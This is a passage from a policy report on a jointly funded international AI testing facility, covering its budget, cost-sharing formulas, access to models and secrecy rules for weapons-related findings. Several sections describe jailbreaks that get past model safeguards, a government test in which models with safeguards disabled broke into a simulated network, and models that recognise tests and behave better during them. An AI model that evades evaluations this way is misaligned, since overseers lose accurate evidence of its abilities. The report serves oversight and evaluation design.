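Staff pay is one of the less certain figures. EMBL's *Annual Report 2025* gives total spending of €358 million, of which 67 per cent went on staff. That comes to about €120,000 for each of its 1,990 full-time-equivalent staff. AI testers would cost more. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told Congress that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in private companies. If the average cost per person were £300,000 instead of £200,000, the total would rise to £120 million.

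Laboratory studies are expensive because they test people as well as models. Typically, volunteers with little training attempt harmless versions of the steps needed to make a pathogen, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in success between the two groups is a much better measure of danger than a written quiz, but the facility would need a laboratory, supervisors and enough volunteers for a meaningful comparison.

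Testing ten models instead of twenty would cut the facility's cost by only £15 million, from £100 million to £85 million. It would need about 45 fewer testers, half as many test runs and half the specialists' hours, but it would still need the building, the guards and most of the computers. The cost per model would rise from £5 million to £8.5 million, so a single busy facility would cost less per model than several quiet ones.

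Even if the true cost of testing were twice the estimate, it would be a small fraction of the cost of the model-building laboratory proposed by the Centre for Future Generations.

### Why the computing bill could grow quickly

The £10 million for running tests could soon be far too little. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined published prices for using AI models with records of how much text the models processed on three benchmarks, covering science questions, competition maths and software repair. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of running the best-performing model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

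Over the same period, the price of reaching any given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Both can be true because the newest models use much more computing for each answer. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of computing falls to a tenth, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, so the test costs ten times as much.

Some individual tests are already expensive. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and running the software benchmark on some models costs thousands of dollars. Gundlach and colleagues left out newer benchmarks for agents, which they say are becoming prohibitively expensive. A testing facility would need to run many tests of that kind.

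If the cost of running tests tripled every year, it would rise from £10 million to £30 million after one year and £90 million after two, bringing the whole budget to £180 million. At the top of the range, test runs alone would cost £180 million after one year.

Such growth may not last. The study covers only nineteen months and three benchmarks, with few results for software repair, where the average cost of a run stayed roughly constant. The facility could also retest older models cheaply, but it would be unsafe to test a new one with too little computing power. The sensible course is to require developers to provide free runs for tests of their own models, and to keep members' money for everything else.

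### Shares based on national income

CERN and EMBL both charge members according to national income. CERN's 25 member states owe 1,232 million Swiss francs for 2026. Germany pays 20.4 per cent, Britain 15.1 per cent, France 13.0 per cent and Estonia 0.2 per cent. The figures for EMBL are similar. France paid 13.9 per cent of its ordinary contributions in 2024, according to EMBL's *People, Processes, Places*, compared with 13.4 per cent at CERN that year.

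Under the basic formula, each member pays B × Y / T, where B is the budget, Y is the member's national income and T is the total national income of all members.

CERN's measure of income is more complicated. CERN's *2011 Budget* (2010) starts with three years of net national income, which is what a country earns after allowing for the wear on its buildings and machines, and adjusts it for indirect taxes and subsidies. It then combines the three years as follows:

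income used = −7/6 × (2007 income) + 2/6 × (2008 income) + 11/6 × (2009 income)

With its negative weight, the formula gives the same result as drawing the best-fitting straight line through the three years and extending it to 2011, the budget year. Finland's income was €131 billion in 2007, €135 billion in 2008 and €121 billion in 2009. The formula gave €115 billion, less than in any of the three years, because it extended the decline to 2011. CERN then converted each country's result into Swiss francs and calculated its share of the total.

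The formula adjusts countries' shares to long-term economic changes without a new negotiation. Greece's share fell from 1.9 per cent in 2011 to 1.0 per cent in 2026, while Poland's rose slightly. Germany's share moved by less than one percentage point between 2024 and 2026, so finance ministries can plan for their contributions.

CERN's convention also lets the council cap any member's share of a programme's cost, though it gives no figure, and reduce the bill for countries with low income per person. CERN has no member as dominant as the United States would be in a testing facility. Suppose the cap is a fraction c of the budget, and one member's income would take it above that. That member pays c × B. Each of the others pays:

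(1 − c) × B × Y / (T − income of the capped member)

If this pushes another member above the cap, the calculation starts again with both of them capped.

### Fixed shares and payment in kind

ITER's members agreed on fixed shares of the construction cost. Euratom, the host, agreed to pay about 45 per cent, and the other six about 9 per cent each, although their economies differ greatly in size. They split the operating costs more evenly, with 34 per cent for Euratom, 13 per cent each for Japan and the United States, and 10 per cent each for China, India, Russia and South Korea.

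Members pay most of ITER's construction costs in kind, by making parts of the reactor and delivering them to France. This appeals to governments because they can spend the money at home and their companies learn to build the parts. ITER credits each part at a value agreed in advance, so a member must usually pay the difference if its part costs more.

Members could supply computing time, buildings, seconded testers or native speakers to check answers, but coordinating these contributions would be harder. If nine members each owed about £6 million and all offered only testers, the facility would have 270 people for 200 posts and no cash for laboratory studies.

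### The same bill split three ways

The next table divides the £100 million budget by three methods: income shares without a cap, income shares capped at 30 per cent, and ITER-style shares, in which the host, Britain, pays 45 per cent and the other members split the rest equally. The sizes of the economies are rounded very roughly, so the amounts only illustrate how the methods differ.

| Country | Economy, $ trillion | Income, no cap | Income, 30% cap | Fixed shares | Income, without US | Fixed shares, without US |
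|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 | 57.0 | 30.0 | 6.1 | – | – |
| Germany | 5 | 9.5 | 15.5 | 6.1 | 22.1 | 6.9 |
| Japan | 4 | 7.6 | 12.4 | 6.1 | 17.7 | 6.9 |
| United Kingdom (host) | 4 | 7.6 | 12.4 | 45.0 | 17.7 | 45.0 |
| France | 3 | 5.7 | 9.3 | 6.1 | 13.3 | 6.9 |
| Australia, Canada and South Korea, each | 2 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| Singapore | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
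| Kenya | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 6.1 | 0.4 | 6.9 |

*Contributions in £ million a year. Without the United States, no country reaches the cap, so one column covers both income methods.*

The United States gains most from fixed shares. It would pay £6.1 million, slightly less than it spends on its own institute. Under an uncapped income formula, it would pay more than seven times its institute's budget, which Congress would probably question. Capping its share at 30 per cent would save it £27 million, but every other member would pay about 63 per cent more.

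Relative to its income, Kenya loses most from fixed shares. It would pay about thirty times as much as under the income formula, and Singapore would pay about six times as much. ITER could use equal shares because its members are all large economies, but a facility that wants small or poor members would have to charge them less.

As host, Britain would pay the most. Its £45 million would be about three-quarters of the £60 million a year planned for its own institute before the latest increase. Britain could contribute part of this in kind. If it supplied the premises and the rented computing power, estimated at £32 million, it would owe £13 million in cash. It would also get most of the jobs and local spending.

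Under the uncapped formula, the other members' bills would more than double if the United States stayed out. With the cap, they would already be paying £70 million of the £100 million, so their bills would rise by only 43 per cent. The cap costs them money while the United States is a member but makes its departure easier to cope with. It would also weaken any American threat to withhold payment.

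The best way to fund a testing facility is for each member country to contribute in proportion to its national income, up to a cap. The host could pay a modest supplement, instead of nearly half the bill, in return for the jobs and spending the facility would bring.

### What went wrong elsewhere

When ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the reactor to start up in 2016. The cost has since grown to several times that amount. In 2024, the ITER Organization proposed a new schedule that would begin research operations in 2034, start using the full fusion fuel in 2039, and add about €5 billion to the cost. The reasons for the delay and added cost included design changes, the pandemic and faults in major parts, such as steel sections of the vacuum chamber that did not fit together accurately enough to weld as planned.

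A testing facility would have much less to build than ITER. It could rent a secure building, start with a few tests and grow, whereas a reactor is no use until nearly all its parts are in place. An overrun on ITER's scale is therefore unlikely, but even a much shorter delay would be damaging. If AI chips are useful for four years, a member that delivers them a year late has wasted a quarter of their useful life. If procurement disputes delay them by two years, the newest models may need different hardware.

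For this reason, members should pay for computing power mainly in cash, and the facility should rent most of it. Members that insist on paying in kind could promise a certain amount of up-to-date computing each year instead of particular chips. They would then have to replace outdated chips.

Political changes have also disrupted payments to ITER. The United States left the project's earlier design phase in the late 1990s and returned in 2003. For 2008, the US administration asked Congress for about $160 million for ITER but received less than $11 million. Other members could meanwhile continue making their parts, but a testing facility would have to pay wages and rent every month.

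In the capped example, the United States pays £30 million. If Congress approved the payment six months late, the facility would be £15 million short, almost twice the £8 million set aside for insurance and reserves. It would need a separate cash fund, which the members could build up before testing began. The financial rules attached to CERN's convention also provide for working capital funds.

Yugoslavia left CERN in 1961 and Spain left at the end of 1968, both largely because of the cost. Spain rejoined in 1983. CERN survived these departures because other members paid most of the costs. Under its convention, a member that wants to leave a programme must normally stay until the end of the following financial year, and the council can set a minimum period of participation with a limit on spending. A testing facility could ask members to commit to an initial five years, which would be long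 enough to include at least one replacement of its computers.

CERN also requires countries that join late to contribute to past capital spending, and uses the money to reduce other members' bills. Without such a charge, countries have a reason to wait while others pay for construction. But a testing facility's original chips would be worth very little five years after it opened, so new members should pay toward the current value of its equipment, plus a share of the cost of developing tests still in use.

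### Should developers pay?

Member contributions need not cover all of the facility's costs. At EMBL, they made up 44 per cent of the €373.6 million income in 2025, and special contributions added 3 per cent. Outside grants supplied 23 per cent, and most of the rest came from other receipts such as donations, course fees and canteen sales. The US National Institutes of Health supplied 15 per cent of the main external grants, about €11 million, although the United States is not a member. A testing facility could likewise accept American grants for particular tests if the United States did not join. But EMBL's grants from the same agency had fallen from about €15 million the year before, so such money cannot replace steady contributions.

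Developers are a more obvious source, since they profit from the models and create the need for testing. Charging them the full cost would mean a fee of about £5 million per model, or 1 per cent of the cost of a £500 million model. A small company or a university might be unable to pay that, so the fee would have to depend on the developer's size or the cost of training.

A facility that depends on fees risks becoming lenient to keep its customers. If one developer submitted eight of the 20 models and fees covered half the budget, that developer would provide £20 million a year, more than any member except the United States in the capped example. If the developer could take its models elsewhere, the facility's director would have a strong reason to avoid upsetting it. Fixed prices, as in the consortium proposal, would not solve this, because developers could still prefer a lenient tester.

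A compulsory levy would be safer. Governments could collect it from every developer above a certain size and pass it on to the facility, which would receive the same amount whether a model passed or failed. The levy should not depend on the number of tests, or the facility would earn more by testing models that did not need testing. Governments would need to pass laws to impose it, and if the United States did not take part, the others might only be able to charge developers for sales in their own markets.

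AI companies have already promised large gifts in kind to government-funded work. Britain is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and HM Treasury says that OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, though the credits may cost the companies much less than their listed value. OpenAI has also pledged £5.6 million to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The project supports research into keeping AI safe and under control, but the same institute also tests OpenAI's models.

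As a condition of testing a model, the facility should require the developer to provide free use of it for the test, with no right to stop that use because of an unwelcome early result. The facility should not rely on general credits from developers for its other work, because a company could decline to renew them after a critical report. Members should pay for that work themselves, and should use a levy to reduce their contributions only once the levy has become law.

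## How would it get access to the models?

A pooled testing facility would most likely get models as the UK AI Security Institute does, by asking developers for them. That works until a developer's own government objects. In 2026 the US government twice acted to keep new American models from foreigners, once with a legal order and once with a request. A developer's home country can therefore effectively veto outside testing, unless that country is a member of the facility or the other members can use access to their markets as a bargaining chip. Testers can download some models without permission, but only after release, when it is too late for a warning to prevent the release.

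### Four routes to a model

| Route | When testers get the model | How closely they can examine it | Who can end the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Often before release | As closely as the developer allows | The developer or its home state |
| Legal duty in the home state | Before release, if the law requires it | As the law provides | The home state |
| Condition of entry to members' markets | Before sale in those markets | As members demand | The developer, by staying out; its home state, by forbidding the transfer |
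| Open release | On release | Completely, including the weights | Nobody, once testers have a copy |

Under a voluntary agreement, testers can get more access than the public has. On 1 December 2026 the British institute published a test in which two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network. The models had their safeguards disabled, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A publicly available model would probably refuse much of this work, so testers would learn how well its safeguards held but not what it could do for someone who bypassed them. OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version of one of the two models, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*.

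Developers that give government institutes access to their models get expertise in return. In May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to hand over models to the American and British institutes before release. Microsoft's head of responsible AI said in IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* that tests for national security risks need knowledge that only such institutes and the agencies around them have. A pooled facility would have less of that knowledge to offer. Microsoft also plans to work with other countries' institutes through the International Network, but it has promised to share priorities and test methods with them, not models.

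These agreements are weak because a developer can stop cooperating whenever it likes. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute has no legal power to demand a model. Parliament would have to pass a law to give it that power. In September 2026, the American campaign group ARI joined others in telling Senate leaders that voluntary commitments reach only as far as the companies allow (ARI, 2026).

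Later that month, six AI companies signed a document with President Trump in which they promised to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A company could keep that promise by hiring a private firm, without sending a model to an international laboratory.

### The American order of June 2026

British testers had good access to Anthropic's models in the spring of 2026. Sharma reports in *Why US has restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos* that the UK AI Security Institute was among the organisations that spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, and it went to far fewer users.

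On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said it had seen the jailbreak used to find only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It obeyed the order but objected that the government had given no written details of its concern. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge who was right.

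*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, called this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It also warned companies that the controls could apply to software that sends requests to the model automatically. A foreign tester could therefore break the rules without holding a copy of the weights.

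The restrictions ended in stages. In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users got Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that the company also promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release. Washington had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

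Under an order like this, a pooled facility would immediately lose nearly all of its testers, because the United States would consider most of them foreigners. Moving the facility to the United States would not help, since the order also covered foreigners there. The founders would need a written exemption from the American government before hiring anyone.

### The dispute over British access

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models,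 and that Washington should go first "because they're American companies".

Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute. Its public announcement said that only certain American organisations could use the model, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to partners abroad. The institute confirmed in a letter that it did not have the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice within a month.

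Politico reported that Anthropic seemed to have gone along with the White House's request, but this is not certain. Anthropic would not comment, and Bloomberg had heard that the company gave the institute no explanation, according to the version of its report on NDTV Profit. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, but ministers never said publicly that the institute had lost access more widely.

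The American official also said the rule was already policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with British testers having worked on Fable 5 before its launch in the spring, unless American agencies had already finished with it.

The request had a reasonable purpose. If a new model can find unknown flaws in common software, a government will want to repair its own systems before the model is widely available. But Britain has systems to repair too, and under this rule it would have to wait for American testers to finish.

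That could take a while if much of the work fell to the American institute. Its budget is roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). AP gives the American institute's latest name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request, 17 days after Politico revealed it. Reuters got no immediate comment from the administration or either company (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would be able to test leading models before release. The Telegraph said he had lobbied for the change, but Narayan credited a summit with King Charles III where ministers talked to technology executives.

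A reporter asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last. He replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which the institute was already testing, according to The Indian Express. The White House's reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, so testing a Google model was weak evidence that the request no longer applied. The December test of GPT-6.2 Astra is much stronger evidence, at least for OpenAI. There seems to be no public confirmation that Anthropic handed over Mythos 5.1.

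Britain had regained access by December, but on the same voluntary terms as before. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be open about the risks and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluations. He also offered its expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Other governments might gain from British advice on testing, but Britain can't promise them access to models it doesn't control.

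### Getting round the veto

Britain has the best-funded institute of its kind and a close alliance with the United States, yet it still needed a minister to lobby to get its access back. A facility with ten members could have ten governments lobby for it. But US officials, who wanted American systems repaired before one ally saw a model, would be more cautious about showing it to ten.

The most direct way to get access would be for the United States to join. The founding treaty could then forbid members to stop their companies from submitting models. The United States would probably refuse that term without some right to test first. The treaty could give the home state a head start of perhaps 30 days, after which the facility would receive the model automatically. This would address the reason the American official gave in September and prevent a slow review from becoming a ban. A government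 that felt threatened enough could still break the treaty, but it would have to do so openly.

A law in a developer's home country would bind the company more firmly than a promise. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the US government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Some developers may not oppose this. During the June dispute, Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe releases if they followed a clear and fair legal process.

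But a power to block models would not by itself require companies to give foreign testers access. Congress would have to name the international facility as an approved tester, and a later Congress could remove it. A legal duty would help the facility get access from a reluctant company, but it would not make the facility any less dependent on the company's government.

Members could instead refuse to let a developer sell a model in their countries until the facility had tested it. The EU already has the legal power to evaluate models on its market. How well such a condition works depends mainly on how much the members buy. Suppose a developer earns £20 billion a year, 2 per cent of it from one small country and 25 per cent from all the facility's members together. A three-month delay in the small country would cost the developer £100 million, which it might accept to keep a secret. The same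 delay in all the members' markets would cost it £1.25 billion.

This threat works on a company that doesn't want to cooperate, but a company whose government has forbidden it to cooperate can only lobby that government, and may fail. Meanwhile, the members would go without the model, and their own businesses would complain.

A market condition also gives members no leverage over a model that its developer is not trying to sell abroad. In September, Britain could not have threatened to keep Mythos 5.1 off the British market, because Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations. Anthropic did want to offer it to foreign partners eventually, so members could have bargained over that later release, but by then any danger from its use in the United States would already have existed for some time.

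A market condition is therefore most useful for supporting an agreement with the developer's home state. Members that account for a quarter of a developer's sales can offer the US government something in return for access, while a small country acting alone can offer very little.

### Open models and Chinese developers

Nobody can stop a facility from testing a model whose weights are public. Its staff can download the model, run it on their own machines, examine its internals and retrain it. They can also repeat a test years later, because the developer can't take back copies of the model even if it decides not to publish its next model's weights.

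The disadvantage is that testers get the model at the same time as everyone else, including criminals. Open models also trail the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their hacking abilities matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

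A facility that tested only open models would miss the most capable systems. It could still do useful work, because users can remove the safeguards on open models more easily than those on closed ones. If it could test closed models too, members would get several months' warning of what anyone might soon be able to download.

It is much less clear whether Chinese developers would submit models before release. The British tests needed no permission, so they are not evidence of whether the companies would be willing. A developer that plans to publish its weights anyway has fairly little to lose by sending them to a laboratory a few weeks early, since the laboratory could steal little that would not soon be public. A good report might also reassure foreign customers. But the developer would risk a bad report just before its launch, and rivals might learn about the model early.

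A Chinese company with a secret, closed model would have much stronger reasons to refuse. China does not belong to the International Network, so the company would be handing its most valuable product to testers from rival governments. The Chinese government could also forbid this, as the US government did with Anthropic.

If China joined the facility, its government would have more reason to let Chinese developers submit their models. But Chinese staff might then work on American models, and an administration that barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using Fable 5 would be unlikely to agree to that. The founders could have separate teams test American and Chinese models with the same methods. Each government would still have to trust results from a team it had no part in, so early access to open Chinese models is more realistic.

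### Where the tests would run

A developer that agrees to a test can let testers use the model over a network, invite them into its offices, or send them the weights.

| | Interface to the developer's servers | Developer's premises | Facility's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Inputs and outputs, with safeguards off if the developer agrees | Potentially everything, including earlier versions and company procedures | The model's internal workings, but not the company around it |
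| Risk of stolen weights | Low | Low to moderate | High |
| Risk to trade secrets | Low | High | Moderate |
| Can the developer see the test questions? | Usually | Probably | No |
| Can the developer stop the test? | Yes, at once | Yes | Not easily |

An interface is the safest choice for the developer. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, notes that outside access can endanger a company's trade secrets and its controls against misuse, and that an interface reduces both risks. If the model's safeguards are switched off, an interface is enough for many tests of dangerous capabilities, including attempts to break into practice networks.

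If the facility tested a model through an interface, its questions would pass through the developer's machines. The agreement could forbid the developer to store or read them, but the facility would struggle to check that it complied. The facility would also struggle to tell whether the model it tested was the same one the developer later sold.

Testers who work inside the company can see much more. Apollo Research, a London company that tests AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers need the same access as employees. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. According to Apollo, testing at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also do harm while only the company's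 own staff are using it. Whether anyone notices depends on how the company monitors its models, which outsiders can't learn by sending prompts.

Apollo has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it has a business interest in the idea. Its point about timing is still a good one and applies to all four routes, since most of them give access to a model only when it is nearly finished.

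Testing on developers' premises would use a lot of the facility's staff. Placing six testers at each of five developers would take 30 of the roughly 90 in the earlier budget. The testers would also learn how the company trains its models and what it plans to sell next. A tester who later returned to a ministry or joined a competitor would take that knowledge with them. Developers would want strict secrecy agreements and a right to refuse individual testers, and they could misuse that right to keep out the most demanding ones.

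Running the model on the facility's own machines allows the most independent test. The questions stay secret, the developer can't cut off access halfway through, and testers can study the model's internal workings. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that outside evaluators need this kind of access to deal with models that recognise tests and behave better during them.

But the facility would then have to protect the weights, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any safeguards. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, or 2 terabytes. Someone could copy them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. If the facility limited all outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the same theft would take about 185 days.

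Testers could work within that limit. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run in the December test used 73.1 million tokens, or pieces of text. At about four bytes each, sending a complete record of the run out of the building would take roughly 40 minutes. A thief could shrink the weights file to a quarter of its size by storing the weights less precisely, but copying it out would still take about 46 days, giving guards a good chance of noticing. The limit would not stop an employee from walking out with a disk, so the facility would also need searches, locked machines and a rule that nobody handles the weights alone.

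Some models might not run at the facility because they may depend on software or chips that the developer designed for them. The developer would then have to share those secrets as well as the weights. Its government might also treat sending the weights abroad as an export. In June, the US government restricted even the use of a model over a network.

The facility should therefore start by testing closed models through interfaces and running open ones on its own machines. It could place small teams at the largest developers once it had a record of keeping secrets. If it asked for the weights of every new model from the start, companies that would have accepted less access would probably refuse to cooperate.

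### When access produces no useful evidence

Leading AI companies have promised to open their operations to outside evaluators, but Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that a tester can have excellent access to a model and still learn little. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) similarly questions whether Anthropic's arrangements for such evaluators will lead to meaningful oversight.

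In the December test, the British institute had access to a very capable model before its release and with its safeguards off, which is about as much access as a government can expect through an interface. The two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, took over the simulated network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

The test shows much less about the danger to a real company. A mistake in the network setup gave the models an easier start than the testers had intended. No human or AI defenders were watching for intruders, and one of Windows' security features was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned that it did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended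 organisation. A better simulation might have solved these problems, but more access to the model would not have solved any of them.

The gap between test results and real use may also widen. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, told NPR that results become less accurate as testers move from single models to groups of agents working together.

Testers depend on the developer for some of what they need, such as time with the model, and the facility should agree on these terms with the developer in writing before a test begins. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so a tester with one week of access could complete only three runs of that length one after another. Running many copies at once would solve this, but only if the developer supplied enough computing power.

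The agreement should also specify which version of the model the facility is testing and require the developer to report later changes. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version the British institute had tested. A member deciding whether its hospitals should use a model would need to know how well the released version's safeguards work, so the facility should briefly test that version too.

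## How would findings that bear on weapons be handled?

A jointly funded facility would probably have to publish a short verdict on each weapons-related test and show the evidence only to a small group of people with security clearance. Members most need to know when a model could help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. But the more governments that learn how the model could help, the more likely the method is to leak. Inspectors of chemical and nuclear sites have handled similar secrets for decades. Their rules would suit a testing facility fairly well, except that they give the inspected state a lot of control over what becomes public.

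### What a finding gives away

Suppose testers find that a model can guide a beginner through a difficult step in making a biological weapon. Their full report would contain the model's score, the verdict that it crosses the danger threshold, the prompts that bypassed its safeguards, the advice it gave, and the marking scheme for judging which advice would work.

A government choosing software for its hospitals needs only the verdict. The developer also needs the prompts to repair the safeguards, and probably needs some of the advice. Hardly anyone needs the marking scheme, which is the most dangerous part because it shows which advice works.

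Publishing a finding that a model can help people make weapons can do harm, even without the details. If the model is already on sale, criminals can learn from the finding which one to use, and if its weights are public, nobody can withdraw the model.

Findings also need to stay secret for longer in some fields than in others. A software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once users have installed a fix, but a way of making a pathogen more dangerous may still work in twenty years. The facility could therefore publish much more about its cyber tests, after a delay, than about its biological ones.

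### Why governments would hold back what they know

British ministers said governments had to test models themselves because the work required secret knowledge. That knowledge is hard to bring to a laboratory with ten owners. A good test question covers something that would help an attacker, so it shows the other members what the question writer's government thinks is possible. Marking the answers reveals more, because it confirms which methods work.

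Testing AI models on nuclear weapons also faces a legal barrier. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states with recognised nuclear weapons may not help other states to acquire them. Shea argues in *The Trilateral Initiative* that this ban logically extends to helping international bodies. Only three of the nine countries in the International Network, Britain, France and the United States, are recognised nuclear powers. If British experts used real weapons knowledge to mark a test in front of colleagues from all nine countries, they would risk breaking the treaty.

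Small groups of allies share secrets more easily. Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States exchange intelligence through the Five Eyes, and all but New Zealand belong to the Network. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, told CEPA that the institute's partnership with the US government was "very robust", which CEPA attributes to the Five Eyes. Even within the Five Eyes, though, the White House wanted American testers to see new models first.

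### Why CERN's rules would not fit

Under Article II of its convention, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and its results must be "published or otherwise made generally available". Article III allows members to withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security.

The ban on military work might be tolerable, since checking whether a criminal could misuse a model is not obviously military work. But armed forces would also be interested in the results, especially on cyberattacks, and a member that disliked a test could claim it broke the ban. A clearer rule would let the facility measure dangers to the public and forbid members from using it to develop weapons.

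The publication rule would be unworkable because it has no exception for dangerous results. Article III lets members withhold what they already know, but it doesn't cover what the laboratory discovers. If a testing facility copied both rules, governments could withhold their best knowledge of pathogens, while the facility would have to publish any dangerous method it found without their help.

### How chemical and nuclear inspectors keep secrets

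The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors visit factories and military sites, so they see both trade secrets and defence secrets. In its confidentiality policy, the OPCW (2017) classifies sensitive information as restricted, protected or highly protected. The state that supplies the information chooses its level, and nobody may lower it without that state's written consent.

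The confidentiality level determines how carefully people must handle the information, but not who may see it. All member states receive the data they need to judge whether the others are complying, and a state may not use secrecy to hide a violation. A testing facility could adopt the same principle, so that a developer's home state could insist on locked rooms and numbered copies but could not keep the other members from learning that the model had failed.

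The detailed rules in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* would also be useful:

- Staff see only what they need for their work, and sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave.
- Inspectors may not record secrets that they come across by accident and that have nothing to do with the inspection.
- Plans and photographs needed only for inspecting one site can stay there under lock and key.
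- A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance to see confidential information about activities on its territory.

Five years is probably too short for confidentiality agreements about biological methods, although the annex also forbids former staff to disclose secrets, with no time limit. The notice period would be too long in an emergency, so the facility should clear its testers before they are needed.

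One of the OPCW's declassification rules would be dangerous to copy. When OPCW staff produce confidential information about a state and classify it for reasons relating to that state, they need the state's written consent to declassify it. At a testing facility, a developer's home state could use such a rule to keep an embarrassing finding secret indefinitely. The facility's director should be able to publish a verdict without anyone's consent.

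Nuclear inspectors have even less freedom to share what they find. The standard agreement of 1972, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), forbids the agency to publish what it learns or pass it to any state. Its board and the staff who need the details may see them. The board may publish summaries about nuclear material, but only if the states concerned agree. A state can also ask inspectors to read its most sensitive designs on its own premises.

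This secrecy makes states more willing to let inspectors in but makes the agency hard for outsiders to check. McIntosh and Burr, in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*, complain that the agency doesn't hold itself to the openness it demands from others. Some documents that researchers can read in American and British archives are still closed to them at the agency's headquarters in Vienna.

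The agency also relies on information from third parties. After the 1991 Gulf War, it learned that Iraq had hidden a huge weapons programme from its inspectors, and it began to look harder for secret sites. When someone leaked a graph to the Associated Press in 2012, the Carnegie Endowment warned that the agency would seriously damage its credibility if it did not vet such material rigorously and handle it carefully. A testing facility would run the same risk if one member's intelligence service supplied its biological test questions, so it should ask experts from another member to check them.

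### A verdict without the secret

Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked through the Trilateral Initiative on a way to inspect nuclear material from weapons without revealing how the weapons were built. They first looked for an instrument that could measure the material but could not pick up secrets, and found none. They then designed an "information barrier", behind which instruments would take sensitive measurements and compare them with agreed public limits, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. Inspectors would see only a pass or a fail.

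Shea, who ran the agency's office for the initiative, reports that its working group found no technical obstacle to using the system. The two governments closed the initiative in 2002 and called it a success. They left each state to sign its own agreement with the agency, but neither had done so when Shea wrote several years later. He blames the Bush and Putin administrations, which were less interested than their predecessors.

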